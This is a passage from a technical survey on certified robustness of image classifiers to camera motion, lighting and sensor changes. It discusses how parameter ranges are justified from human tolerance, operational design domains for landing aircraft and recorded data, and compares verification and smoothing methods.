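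The evidence on whether tractability determined the ranges is mixed. Several single-transformation ranges go well beyond what earlier tools could handle. Li and colleagues certified 97.6% of MNIST digits for contrast and brightness changes of 50%, while DeepG certified at most 0.4% for changes of 30%. When they widened the ImageNet brightness range from 40% to 50%, certified accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so 40% was not the limit of what they could prove. If they had wanted a flattering ImageNet score, they would also have picked a rotation range narrower than 30 degrees.

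The ranges shrink, however, when transformations are combined. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues allow translations of 100 pixels alone but only 10 pixels together with blur, brightness and contrast, and they halve the contrast and brightness ranges. Korzh and colleagues reduce translation from 56 pixels to 3 and narrow the range of contrast factors from 0.6–1.4 to 0.95–1.05. Lighting does not vary less when the camera also moves, so the likeliest reason for the smaller ranges is that few images could have been certified against wider combinations.

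### What a wider range costs

Fischer and colleagues report how certified accuracy falls as the required angle grows:

| Images | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 30% | 27% | 22% |
| ImageNet (sampled error bound) | 32% | 29% | 22% | 16% |

Widening the range from 10 to 30 degrees hardly changes the score on MNIST but almost halves it on ImageNet. Preparing for large angles also lowers the score at small ones. The CIFAR-10 system in the table, set up for 30 degrees, certified 30% of images at 10 degrees, while a version set up for only 10 degrees certified 37%.

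How quickly the score falls as the range widens also depends on the certification method. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, widening the CIFAR-10 rotation range from 10 to 30 degrees reduced their own method's score from 70.6% to 63.6% and DeepG's from 62.5% to 10.6%. Reporting only the scores at 10 degrees would hide most of the difference between the two methods.

Users of smoothing must also choose the range before they build the classifier, because the spread of the random draws has to suit that range. For blur on ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified no images with a narrow distribution of draws. With a distribution twice as wide, they certified 51.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 63.4% to 59.2%. Smoothing for rotation reduces accuracy far more. Their smoothed ImageNet classifier for 30 degrees labels 46.2% of upright images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an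 ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attack they tried, the ordinary network still labeled 37.0% correctly and the smoothed one 37.8%. The smoothed classifier is proven robust on 30.4% of images, whereas the ordinary network has no such proof. But if the camera never tilts by more than 5 degrees, most of the lost accuracy comes from protecting against rotations that the system will not encounter.

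### Combined transformations

A landing aircraft can roll while the light changes. As in the three-pixel example, separate certificates for roll and lighting do not cover both changes at once.

A joint certificate is much harder to obtain. If a deterministic tool needs 30 pieces for each parameter, it needs 30⁴ = 810,000 pieces for four parameters together. Smoothing has a different problem. In the method of Korzh and colleagues, the network must label more than half of the randomly changed copies correctly. Suppose it labels 70% correctly after random contrast changes and 70% after random shifts. If the two effects are independent, it labels 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% correctly after both changes, so the certificate fails even though either change alone could be certified.

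On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 46% of images for brightness changes within 0.2 and translations up to 56 pixels. They certified 9% for contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and translations up to 25 pixels. Adding brightness changes within 0.2 reduced this to 6%, even with translations limited to 15 pixels. They certified 20% for translation, blur, brightness and contrast together, over much narrower ranges. They attribute the low scores to "over smoothed" classifiers, in which the correct label often fails to win half of the votes, and consider the scores underestimates.

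Other results support that explanation. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet images for the same four changes over wider ranges, so 20% is not a ceiling. Their method is not always better, though. When Korzh and colleagues ran it on brightness combined with translation, it certified 2% of images, while their own method certified 46%. On translation alone, they got 28% with Li and colleagues' method, although Li and colleagues report 50.0% over a range that contains the one tested. Differences in training, smoothing noise and how image borders are filled may all contribute to such gaps. A low score for a combination is therefore weak evidence of how often the network would really fail.

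### Equal steps, unequal changes

Even a well-chosen number can stand for very different changes in different pictures. Suppose that in a dark picture an object has the pixel value 0.2 and its background 0.1. Raising the brightness by 0.4 gives 0.6 and 0.5, and the object remains visible. In a bright picture with values of 0.9 and 0.8, both pixels reach the maximum of 1 and the object disappears. (Li and colleagues leave out the cut-off at 1. Their certificate for the bright picture therefore covers values of 1.3 and 1.2, which an ordinary image file cannot store, and not the blank patch that a camera would record.)

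Rotation has a similar problem. A 10-degree turn moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by less than 2 pixels, but it moves the corner of a 224-pixel picture by about 28, so the effect on a network depends on where the important detail is. Contrast factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are also lopsided, because the first halves every difference between pixels while the second increases it by only half.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, add that the effect of one parameter can depend on the values of the others. They conclude that requirements should limit how much a picture visibly changes instead of limiting the parameter.

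### Ranges from human tolerance

Hu and colleagues propose that a vision system should not be affected by a change that doesn't affect people's decisions. They started with 50 transformations from two software collections and used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to select the 45 that could matter for safety. They then removed those without a continuous range and kept one per hazard, which left eight: brightness, contrast, defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

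Their measure of visual change, Δv, combines two existing measures of image quality. One checks whether a person could see any difference at all. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), is 1 for a picture as good as the original, lower for a degraded one and above 1 for an improved one. The definition is

Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise.

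In one example, a brightness change to a photograph of a car scores 0.507 and defocus blur scores 0.985. Visual information fidelity (VIF) applies only to changes that resemble local fading plus noise. Rotation moves the picture's content instead, so this approach cannot justify a range of angles.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and then said whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each transformation, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers in all. The team repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

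The team then sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people's performance dropped significantly. This gave two thresholds per transformation, one for the accuracy of the answers and one for giving the same answer as on the original:

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
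| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

People tolerated less frost and compression on CIFAR-10, whose small pictures already look blurred, than on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues warn against using thresholds from one kind of image for another. Oddly, the same-answer threshold for contrast is higher on CIFAR-10 (0.86) than on ImageNet (0.28). Some of the thresholds may be quite imprecise. The team repeated the estimates on two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant change. But they compared each subset with the full set that contains it, which makes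 agreement likely.

None of the 13 trained networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The ImageNet failures are less serious than they sound, because most gaps were below half a percentage point. With Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet50 had an accuracy of 99.53% on original pictures and 99.08% on noisy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points for the difference. To pass with that much uncertainty, a network would have to score a full point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals. No network could have done this, because its score would have to exceed 100%. The CIFAR-10 failures are more convincing, since one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

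All of these results are averages over sampled batches of images transformed with random parameters, so they are not proofs. A network could meet the requirement on average and still fail at particular parameter values.

Still, the thresholds could supply ranges for certificates. For each test image, an engineer could search for the parameter values that keep Δv below the threshold and run a verifier over that range. The range would be wide for a dark picture and narrow for a bright one. But the thresholds describe average performance over many pictures. At a given Δv, people may recognise most cars but miss one that is small or half hidden. Certifying every picture up to the average threshold would sometimes require the model to give a label that people could not.

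### Is a person the right standard?

One reason to base parameter ranges on human tolerance is that automated driving replaces human drivers. Hu and colleagues argue that a machine should at minimum handle the changes that do not trouble a person. Labels also come from people, so once nobody can tell whether a picture shows a car, it is unclear how useful it would be to prove that its label stays the same. Human tolerance is therefore a sensible upper limit on a range, even where it isn't a good target.

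Human tolerance has several weaknesses as a target. Showing people an image for only 200 milliseconds makes the comparison with networks fairer, but drivers look for longer and see the scene move. Ordinary human sight offers no comparison for the infrared wildfire detector of Refaeli and colleagues. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) tested 7,718 people on 14 transformations. Unlike networks, people handled different types of noise about equally well, so their tolerance for one type does not predict how a network will handle another. No network matched people over the whole range of severity, though a few did slightly better at particular levels.

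The more basic problem is that the image changes people can tolerate do not show which conditions occur. People can recognise a car in a picture with a heavy colour cast that no working camera would produce, and they may fail to see one in fog that an automated vehicle will meet. Widening the certified range to include such fog would not help much, because the system needs to detect that it cannot see and then slow down or hand over control.

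### Ranges from the operational design domain

An ODD describes conditions that occur, but in terms of the world rather than the image. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats it as a set of statements that limit attributes of the surroundings and the vehicle. The paper's example allows a vehicle to drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians and at up to 60 km/h. None of these statements contains a contrast factor or an angle in the image, so someone has to translate them into image parameters.

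Parameter ranges are easier to justify for landing systems because their ODDs already contain angles. *LARD* (2023), a collection of runway images, used aeronautical standards to define an approach with roll (wing tilt) and yaw (sideways turn of the nose) within 10 degrees and pitch (nose up or down) between −8 and 0 degrees. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) turned the same ranges into a requirement that the system permit a landing anywhere within them.

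*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) has since revised the ranges. Roll may now reach 30 degrees between 6,000 and 4,500 metres from the runway threshold, 15 degrees between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees between 2,500 and 280 metres. Yaw may reach 24 degrees for most of the approach. A roll certificate for the 2023 range would therefore cover only the last of the three roll segments. *LARD 2.0* also adds a band with tolerance margins around the ODD for positions close to its boundary.

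An ODD can also reflect what is convenient for researchers. Bougacha and colleagues kept the restriction to good weather partly because some of their image sources cannot show night or bad weather. An ODD for an actual product would need a better reason for this restriction.

### From roll and mounting tolerance to a rotation range

A worked example using the revised roll ranges assumes that the camera looks along the aircraft's roll axis, so a roll rotates the picture by the same angle. It also assumes that the mounting bracket may be off by 0.5 degrees and may bend by another 0.3 degrees between inspections.

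If the test image comes from a simulator with level wings and a perfectly aligned camera, the certificate for the last segment has to cover

±(10 + 0.5 + 0.3) = ±10.8 degrees.

For the most distant segment the result is ±30.8 degrees. The common benchmark ranges of 10 and 30 degrees would both fall just short.

Now suppose the test image is a photograph taken from another aircraft at a recorded roll of 4 degrees. That camera may also be misaligned by 0.8 degrees, so the total tolerance is 1.6 degrees. To cover every roll angle from −10 to 10 degrees, the range of image rotations must run from −10 − 4 − 1.6 = −15.6 degrees to 10 − 4 + 1.6 = 7.6 degrees. A symmetric range of ±10.8 degrees would be too narrow on one side and wider than necessary on the other.

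A certificate is supposed to hold for every permitted aircraft, including one with both errors at their maximum, so the tolerances have to be added in full, which here gives 0.8 degrees. Engineers often combine independent tolerances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is reasonable for a typical aircraft but here gives only 0.58 degrees.

The range should also depend on distance. A single range of 30.8 degrees for the whole approach would include steep rolls just before touchdown, which the ODD excludes. Proving robustness to those rolls would take extra effort, and the proof might fail needlessly. Pitch and yaw are more complicated because they shift and distort the image instead of rotating it about its centre. Bougacha and colleagues also point out that successive rotations affect one another, so limits on roll, pitch and yaw do not translate into three independent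 ranges in the image.

Sensor tolerances can be handled the same way. If a camera's gain can vary by 5% and its pixel values are proportional to the light, the contrast factor runs from 0.95 to 1.05. This happens to be the narrow range in the four-way test of Korzh and colleagues. This range covers differences between cameras but not the change in light from noon to dusk.

### Ranges from recorded operation

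Where nobody can write down the limits in advance, recorded data may supply them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition. Its value αᵢ is 1 at the condition itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition, they combine the values from all N recorded ones into

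α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N),

and count the new condition as inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold.

Suppose the recorded roll angles are 0 and 4 degrees, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees is centred on each. At 2 degrees both curves have the value 0.61, so α = 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At 8 degrees α is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the method accepts 2 degrees and rejects 8. In practice, the method sets the widths of the curves from the spacing of the data. It uses separate records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of future conditions, if those conditions come from the same source as the records.

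The team tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew, using about 622,000 and 386,000 recorded aircraft states rather than images. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the true ODD. But with a permitted exclusion rate of 10%, it recognised only 59% and 46%, respectively, of the conditions that did belong, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the ODD.

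The shape of the region also matters. In another test, part of the ODD was removed to see whether each method would detect the gap. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the gap. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.55% once it had examples of excluded conditions. Certificates normally use a separate interval for each parameter, and the box these intervals form always contains the convex hull, so it would accept at least as many impossible conditions. These extra conditions make a certificate harder to prove but do not make it unsafe.

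Choosing too narrow a range is the dangerous error, and data alone can hardly rule it out. Suppose an airline records the largest roll angle in each of n comparable landings. The chance that the next landing exceeds all of them is 1 in n + 1. After 1,000 landings, it is still about 0.1%. Reducing it to one in a million would take about a million landings, all under unchanged conditions.

Christensen and colleagues stress that their method shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. An unsafe manoeuvre that pilots often fly would fall inside the ODD, while a safe but rare one might be left out. Recorded data are therefore more useful for checking a range from another source than for setting one. If a single recorded approach exceeds the certified roll angle, the range is too narrow for actual operation. Even if none does, the range may still be too narrow for a gust missing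 from the recordings.

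## How well does a transformed image stand in for a moved camera?

A certified range can match an aircraft's roll limits exactly and still cover the wrong images if the formula used to transform them doesn't reproduce what a moving camera records. For an ideal camera, geometry mostly determines whether it does. Some camera movements only rearrange the image, while others change it in ways that depend on how far away objects are.

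### Turning the camera

An ideal "pinhole" camera records only light that passes through a single point, the camera centre. Suppose a point in the scene lies X metres to the right of the centre, Y metres below it and Z metres in front. It appears at the pixel position

u = x_c + f·X/Z, v = y_c + f·Y/Z.

Here (x_c, y_c) is the pixel on the optical axis, the line straight ahead through the lens, and f is the focal length in pixels. A pixel's position depends only on the ratios X/Z and Y/Z, so it gives the direction of a point but not its distance.

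If the camera turns about its centre, all directions rotate together. Two points on one line of sight stay on one line of sight, however far apart they are. The new picture is therefore a rearrangement of the old one, whatever the scene contains. The matrix that describes it is the homography

H = K R K⁻¹,

where K contains f, x_c and y_c. Reading from the right, K⁻¹ turns a pixel (u, v, 1) into a direction, R rotates that direction, and K turns it back into a pixel. Dividing the first two entries of the result by the third gives the new position.

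For roll, which is a turn about the optical axis, the third entry is always 1. H then reduces to a rotation of the image about (x_c, y_c), and the focal length no longer matters. Rotation certificates therefore model a rolling camera correctly, apart from the borders and interpolation, provided the program rotates the image about (x_c, y_c). Cropping can move that point away from the middle of the picture.

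Pitch and yaw do more than rotate the image. If a and b are a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the optical axis, the formulas of Durand and colleagues for a yaw of ψ reduce to

a′ = f·(a + f·tan ψ)/(f − a·tan ψ), b′ = f·b/(f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ).

Both denominators depend on a, so one side of the picture grows while the other shrinks. An affine map, meaning any combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing, cannot do this because it keeps parallel lines parallel. The verification tools that Durand and colleagues build on handle only affine changes.

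### A square after a 10-degree yaw

In a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high with f = 500, a square has its corners 200 pixels to either side of the optical axis and 200 above or below it. After a yaw of 10 degrees, the right-hand corners are at a = 310 and b = ±218.5, and the left-hand corners are at a = −104 and b = ±189.7. The vertical edges were both 400 pixels high, but the right one is now 437 and the left one 379.

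An affine map has to give both edges the same height. The best compromise is 408 pixels, which leaves every corner about 14 pixels from its true position. Any other affine map puts at least one corner further off. For a yaw of 1 degree, the error is about 1.4 pixels.

These errors matter because of the containment premise. If the square is a white sign on a dark background, a corner that is even 1.4 pixels off makes some pixel dark that should be white. The residual is then close to the full contrast between sign and background, which is far more than current certified training can tolerate. A certificate over all affine maps would therefore not cover a 10-degree camera yaw, and in a sharp picture it might not cover 1 degree.

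### Moving the camera

When a camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by a distance s, a point at depth Z shifts by f·s/Z pixels in the image. With f = 500 and a movement of 10 cm, a sign 5 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and a building 50 metres away by 1 pixel. A single photograph doesn't record Z, so no formula that uses only the photograph can reproduce this difference, which is called parallax. The movement also uncovers parts of the building that the sign was hiding, and the original photograph has no pixels for them.

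Pure rotation is also rare, because cameras usually turn about a point other than their own centre. If a camera sits 2 metres in front of the axis about which a vehicle turns, a 10-degree yaw moves it about 35 cm. This movement shifts an object 5 metres away by roughly 35 pixels in the image, on top of the shift from the rotation itself. At a distance of 1 km the extra shift is under a fifth of a pixel, so a rotation formula suits a distant runway much better than a nearby pedestrian.

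Flat surfaces are an exception, since the surface itself fixes the depth of every point on it. Let **X** be a point's coordinates relative to the first camera position. Its coordinates relative to the second are R**X** + t, where R is the rotation and t the translation between the two. The points of a plane satisfy nᵀ**X** + d = 0, where n is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the plane and the size of d is the plane's distance from the first camera. So −nᵀ**X**/d equals 1 for every point on the plane. Multiplying t by this 1 gives R**X** + t = (R − t nᵀ/d)**X**, and the mapping between the two pictures is

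H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

The translation enters the formula only as t/d, so moving the camera 10 cm has the same effect on the image of a plane 10 metres away as moving it 1 metre has for a plane 100 metres away. For a very distant plane, this term approaches zero, leaving the formula for pure rotation.

Real video gives some idea of how much misalignment a single homography leaves. *CamFlow+* (2026) aligns video frames with a more flexible model of camera motion. In its visual comparisons, methods that fit one homography per pair of frames left more misalignment in scenes with parallax or moving objects. Even the flexible model, which had the best average score, reached a signal-to-noise ratio of only 32.3 decibels in the parts of the picture that camera motion affects. That corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2.4% of the brightness range, or 6 levels out of 255, and the error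 at the worst pixel must be larger.

### Certificates for flat scenes

In 2026, Durand and colleagues published a verification method based on this geometry. It extends the piecewise-linear bounds of Batten and colleagues by using the inverse homography to find the point in the original image that each new pixel comes from.

The extension needs care because a homography involves a division whose denominator reaches zero at certain angles. The source point then goes to infinity, which would invalidate the Lipschitz constant that makes the limits sound. Durand and colleagues found that these angles lie between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they verify. They also prove that a pixel's source point moves fastest either at an end of the range or at one angle they can calculate, so finding the constant takes little computation. On CIFAR-10 image rotations of up to 5 degrees, which the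 older method can also handle, their program was about 89% faster.

The method assumes a flat scene, a lens whose distortion is known and already corrected, and no object blocking the view. Under these assumptions, the proofs are deterministic. The verifier, VENUS, is "complete", so it can decide every case given enough time. But it checks the enclosing set of images, so a violation it finds may not match any actual camera position.

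The team tested networks from an annual verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs:

| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
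| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Undecided cases, all movements | | 0 | 2 | 178 |

The verifier, VENUS, ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases, so the zeros for traffic signs may understate robustness. If all 178 were in fact robust, the average over the six movements would be about 30%. VENUS needed 89 minutes on average to verify a traffic sign, so a longer time limit would have required much more computation. It also ran out of time on larger CIFAR-10 networks. For one of them, it proved robustness to yaw for 6 images and left 50 undecided.

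Durand and colleagues attribute the better results for roll and sideways movement to both being affine and to training often including such changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because by their formulas vertical movement over flat ground is also affine (it only stretches the picture vertically), yet only 24% of CIFAR-10 images passed.

The metres in the table also have little physical meaning. MNIST digits are scans of handwriting, with no camera position or focal length, and the team chose focal lengths that made the angles comparable across datasets. Their formulas treat sideways movement as a shear, which is correct for the ground in front of a level camera. A traffic sign facing the camera would shift without shearing, so the translation results are more relevant to road markings than to signs. Because the formula shifts each pixel in proportion to its distance below the horizon,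 it also moves anything above the horizon the opposite way, whereas the real sky would stay still.

Yaw and pitch avoid these problems, since rotation doesn't depend on the scene. On MNIST the verified share falls quickly as the yaw range widens:

| Yaw from 0° up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

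Some of this decline probably comes from the method, because straight-line limits fit less well over a wide range. The 0% at 10 degrees therefore doesn't show that every digit has an angle at which the network fails. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to cut the range into smaller pieces, which helped Super-DeepG with image rotation.

### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether a runway is visible, using images from *LARD*. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible, and left out those in which the runway covered 1 to 25 pixels, which made the task easier. The training data included random rotations of up to 10 degrees and some perspective distortion, but the team used no method designed to make the network certifiable. The classifier labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of the 187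 visible runways.

Verification was run only on correctly labelled pictures. Of these, 16% were certified for camera translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

The rotation result is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on flat terrain and because the roll and yaw limits in *LARD 2.0* are far wider than 1 degree. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, each pixel at this resolution covers about 2 degrees, so the proofs failed for shifts of around half a pixel.

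The translation result is harder to interpret because how much the image changes depends on the camera's height. For a level camera 30 metres above the runway, moving 10 cm sideways or vertically shifts the ground in the image by at most about 0.05 pixels. If the calculation used realistic heights, the proofs failed for almost invisible changes. If it used a much smaller height, moving 10 cm would change the image more than it would on a real approach.

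A certificate over camera angles also needs a limit on the error in the assumed angles. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes guaranteed limits on a camera's position and orientation from a picture. A runway system could use these limits as its parameter range.

### New scenery at the border

When the camera turns, it captures part of the scene that was outside the original picture. In the 640-pixel example, a yaw of 10 degrees brings in a strip 112 pixels wide, about 17% of the picture, and a yaw of 1 degree brings in 12 pixels. A real camera records whatever is there, perhaps a pedestrian at the roadside, whereas the transformed image has to be filled in with made-up pixels, called padding.

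Durand and colleagues compared five kinds of padding on CIFAR-10. Besides plain black and grey, they repeated the outermost pixels ("replicate"), mirrored the picture ("reflect") and continued it from the opposite edge ("wrap"):

| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Replicate | Reflect | Wrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0 to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

At 2.5 degrees, the smoother borders raised the verified share by about 8 percentage points, and at 5 degrees the choice of border hardly mattered. On traffic signs, mirrored borders left the results unchanged. A higher score doesn't make a border more realistic. A proof that uses mirrored trees covers only one guess about what lies outside the frame, even though the trees may look plausible. For rotations, engineers can avoid guessing by starting with a wider photograph and cropping it after rotating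 it.

Padding can also determine whether a proof works. The smoothing theorem behind *TSS* requires two shifts in a row to equal one shift by their sum. With black padding, moving a row of four pixels with values 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right gives 0, 1, 2, 3, and moving it back gives 1, 2, 3, 0. The two shifts add up to zero, but the last pixel has changed. Li and colleagues therefore use reflection padding, which they treat as meeting the requirement. For black padding, they suggest checking every shift by brute force, which is possible because there are finitely many whole-pixel shifts. A range of 20 pixels either way along both axes contains 41² = 1,681 of them.

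Reflection padding meets the requirement only if the picture is treated as a window onto an endless pattern of mirrored copies, so that shifting back recovers what left the frame. If a program stores only the visible pixels and mirrors them afresh at each step, shifting 1, 2, 3, 4 one pixel to the right gives 1, 1, 2, 3, and shifting back gives 1, 2, 3, 3, so the 4 is lost. As with the endless pattern, a camera that pans away and back sees the same scene again, but the real scene beyond the frame is not a mirror image of the part inside it.

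### Camera movement through a point cloud

A three-dimensional model of the scene can handle parallax and uncovered background. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, used a point cloud, a dense set of coloured points in space. (This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who measured human tolerance.) To compute the view from a new camera position, their program projects all the points and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that falls on it, so near objects hide far ones.

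The certificate comes from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over views from random camera positions around the original. The formula for the certified radius is the same as for brightness when the camera moves along or around a single axis. Every view comes directly from the point cloud, so two movements in a row equal one combined movement without the interpolation error that complicates image rotation. The theorem also covers turning and moving together by adding their parameters. This isn't exact in general, since a turn changes the direction of the movement that follows it, but the experiments used one axis at a time.

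The team built a simulated room, MetaRoom, and photographed 20 household objects on a table from six directions each. With 1,000 random camera positions per picture and 99% confidence, they certified the following shares for two standard network designs:

| Camera movement | Range | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards or away from the object | ±10 cm | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 83.3% | 70.8% |
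| Vertical | ±5 cm | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 91.7% | 96.7% |

The certified score is only slightly below the score measured in testing, at least for movement towards or away from the object. The smoothed ResNet-50 withstood all 100 positions tried per picture on 82.5% of the pictures, and was certified on 81.7%. With only 120 test pictures, a score near 82% has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points.

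These scores are far higher than those of Durand and colleagues, but the guarantee is weaker and harder to use. It protects the vote, so a robot needs pictures from many nearby positions for each classification, which it can get by computing them from a point cloud of its surroundings or by moving its camera. On a real robot arm, the team moved the camera to ten random positions for each vote and tested without certifying. Movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 83.3% to between 74.6% and 82.5%, depending on the axis. The vote raised these worst-case scores by at most 3.5 points, or four of the 114 test pictures.

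*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to shake the camera. As a simulated camera moves, each pixel keeps its colour until it shows a different point of the cloud. If the computed views are close enough together, each pixel in any view between two neighbours has the same colour as in one of them. Smoothing with pixel noise can then account for the differences between views, so the robot needs only noisy copies of a single photograph. For movements of up to 10 mm towards or away from the object, this method took about 3,500 computed views, compared with 10,000 before.

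The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the abstract is the new method's result as a share of the older method's. At 10 mm, the new method certified 39.2% of pictures and the older one 49.1%. In 2022, the older method had certified 81.7% over a range ten times as wide, but it used networks trained on camera movement, whereas this comparison used networks trained on pixel noise.

A variant of the method needs only a point cloud from one viewpoint, such as one from a depth camera, and certified 40.0%. But it assumes that hidden points stay behind the visible points next to them as the camera moves. A child stepping out from behind a parked car would violate this assumption. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their computed views may differ from real images and that they have not validated the method in the real world. In the earlier work, the simulated room had rough surfaces to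 avoid reflections. On a wet road or a glossy sign, the colour of a point changes with the viewing angle, which a point cloud with fixed colours cannot represent.

The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Scene data | Guarantee | Needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durand and colleagues | Focal length and, for translation, the plane's position | Deterministic, for the network itself | One photograph, one run |
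| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | Dense point cloud | Statistical, for a vote | Views from many camera positions |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Point cloud, from one viewpoint if necessary | Statistical, for a vote | One photograph, many noisy copies |

At 99% confidence, up to one certificate in a hundred may be false. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) describes this rate as too high for safety-critical uses and instead computes deterministic proofs from a point cloud. Such proofs have so far been limited to tiny movements, such as 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees on 32-by-56-pixel images in the MetaRoom task of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Smoothing covered ranges 10,000 times as wide in the same simulated room. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via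 Set-Based Training* (2026) extends both kinds of smoothing from labels to behaviour, to verify which actions a robot may take when its view changes.

### Speed, lenses and moving objects

All these methods describe a camera by its position and orientation at one instant. A real exposure takes time, so the picture also depends on how fast the camera is moving. If a vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second, its camera turns 0.3 degrees during a 10-millisecond exposure. With a focal length of 500 pixels, that smears the middle of the picture over about 2.6 pixels. A homography warps a sharp picture without adding this blur.

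Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the picture row by row. If reading all the rows takes 20 milliseconds, the camera turns another 0.6 degrees between the top and bottom rows. Vertical edges then lean by about 5 pixels, and no single rotation R describes the whole picture. To cover blur and rolling shutter, a certificate would need the turning rate, the exposure time and the readout time as extra parameters.

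Lens errors are smaller but persistent. If the true focal length is 1% longer than the calibrated value, the formula misplaces the center of the image by almost a pixel after a 10-degree yaw. Lens distortion left after correction adds more error, usually most near the edges. Focal length and distortion are fixed properties of a particular camera, so engineers can measure these errors and include them in the parameter range.

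Moving objects also change the image, in ways that can't be predicted from measurements of the camera. A car that crosses the view at 15 metres per second, 20 metres away, moves about 37 pixels in a tenth of a second while the background stays still. The homography and the point cloud both assume that nothing in the scene moves, so their certificates cover other views of the same moment but not changes caused by objects moving between frames.

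## How well do brightness and contrast stand in for changes of light and sensor?

Pixel values also change when the camera stays still and only the light or the camera's settings vary. Certificates usually represent such changes as a·x + b, where x is a stored pixel value, a is a contrast factor and b is a brightness offset. How well this formula fits depends on where the change happens between the light source and the image file.

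### From the light source to the image file

The sun or a lamp lights a surface, the surface reflects part of the light, and the lens directs some of it onto the sensor. For one pixel and one colour, the sensor's reading is roughly

u = E·L·R + v + n,

where L is the illumination, R is the share of light that the surface reflects towards the camera, and E is the exposure. Stray light scattered inside the lens adds v, and n is random noise. The camera cuts the reading off at 1, the highest value it can record. It then applies a tone curve, which gives dark tones more of the 256 storage levels. A common approximation is

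x = min(u, 1)^(1/2.2).

A colour camera also balances red, green and blue before the tone curve, and most cameras compress the finished picture.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses the term "point transformation" for a change in which each new pixel value depends only on the old value of the same pixel. Brightness and contrast changes are point transformations. When one setting applies to the whole picture, pixels with equal values stay equal to each other, so these changes cannot reproduce an effect that makes equal pixels differ, such as a shadow across one of them.

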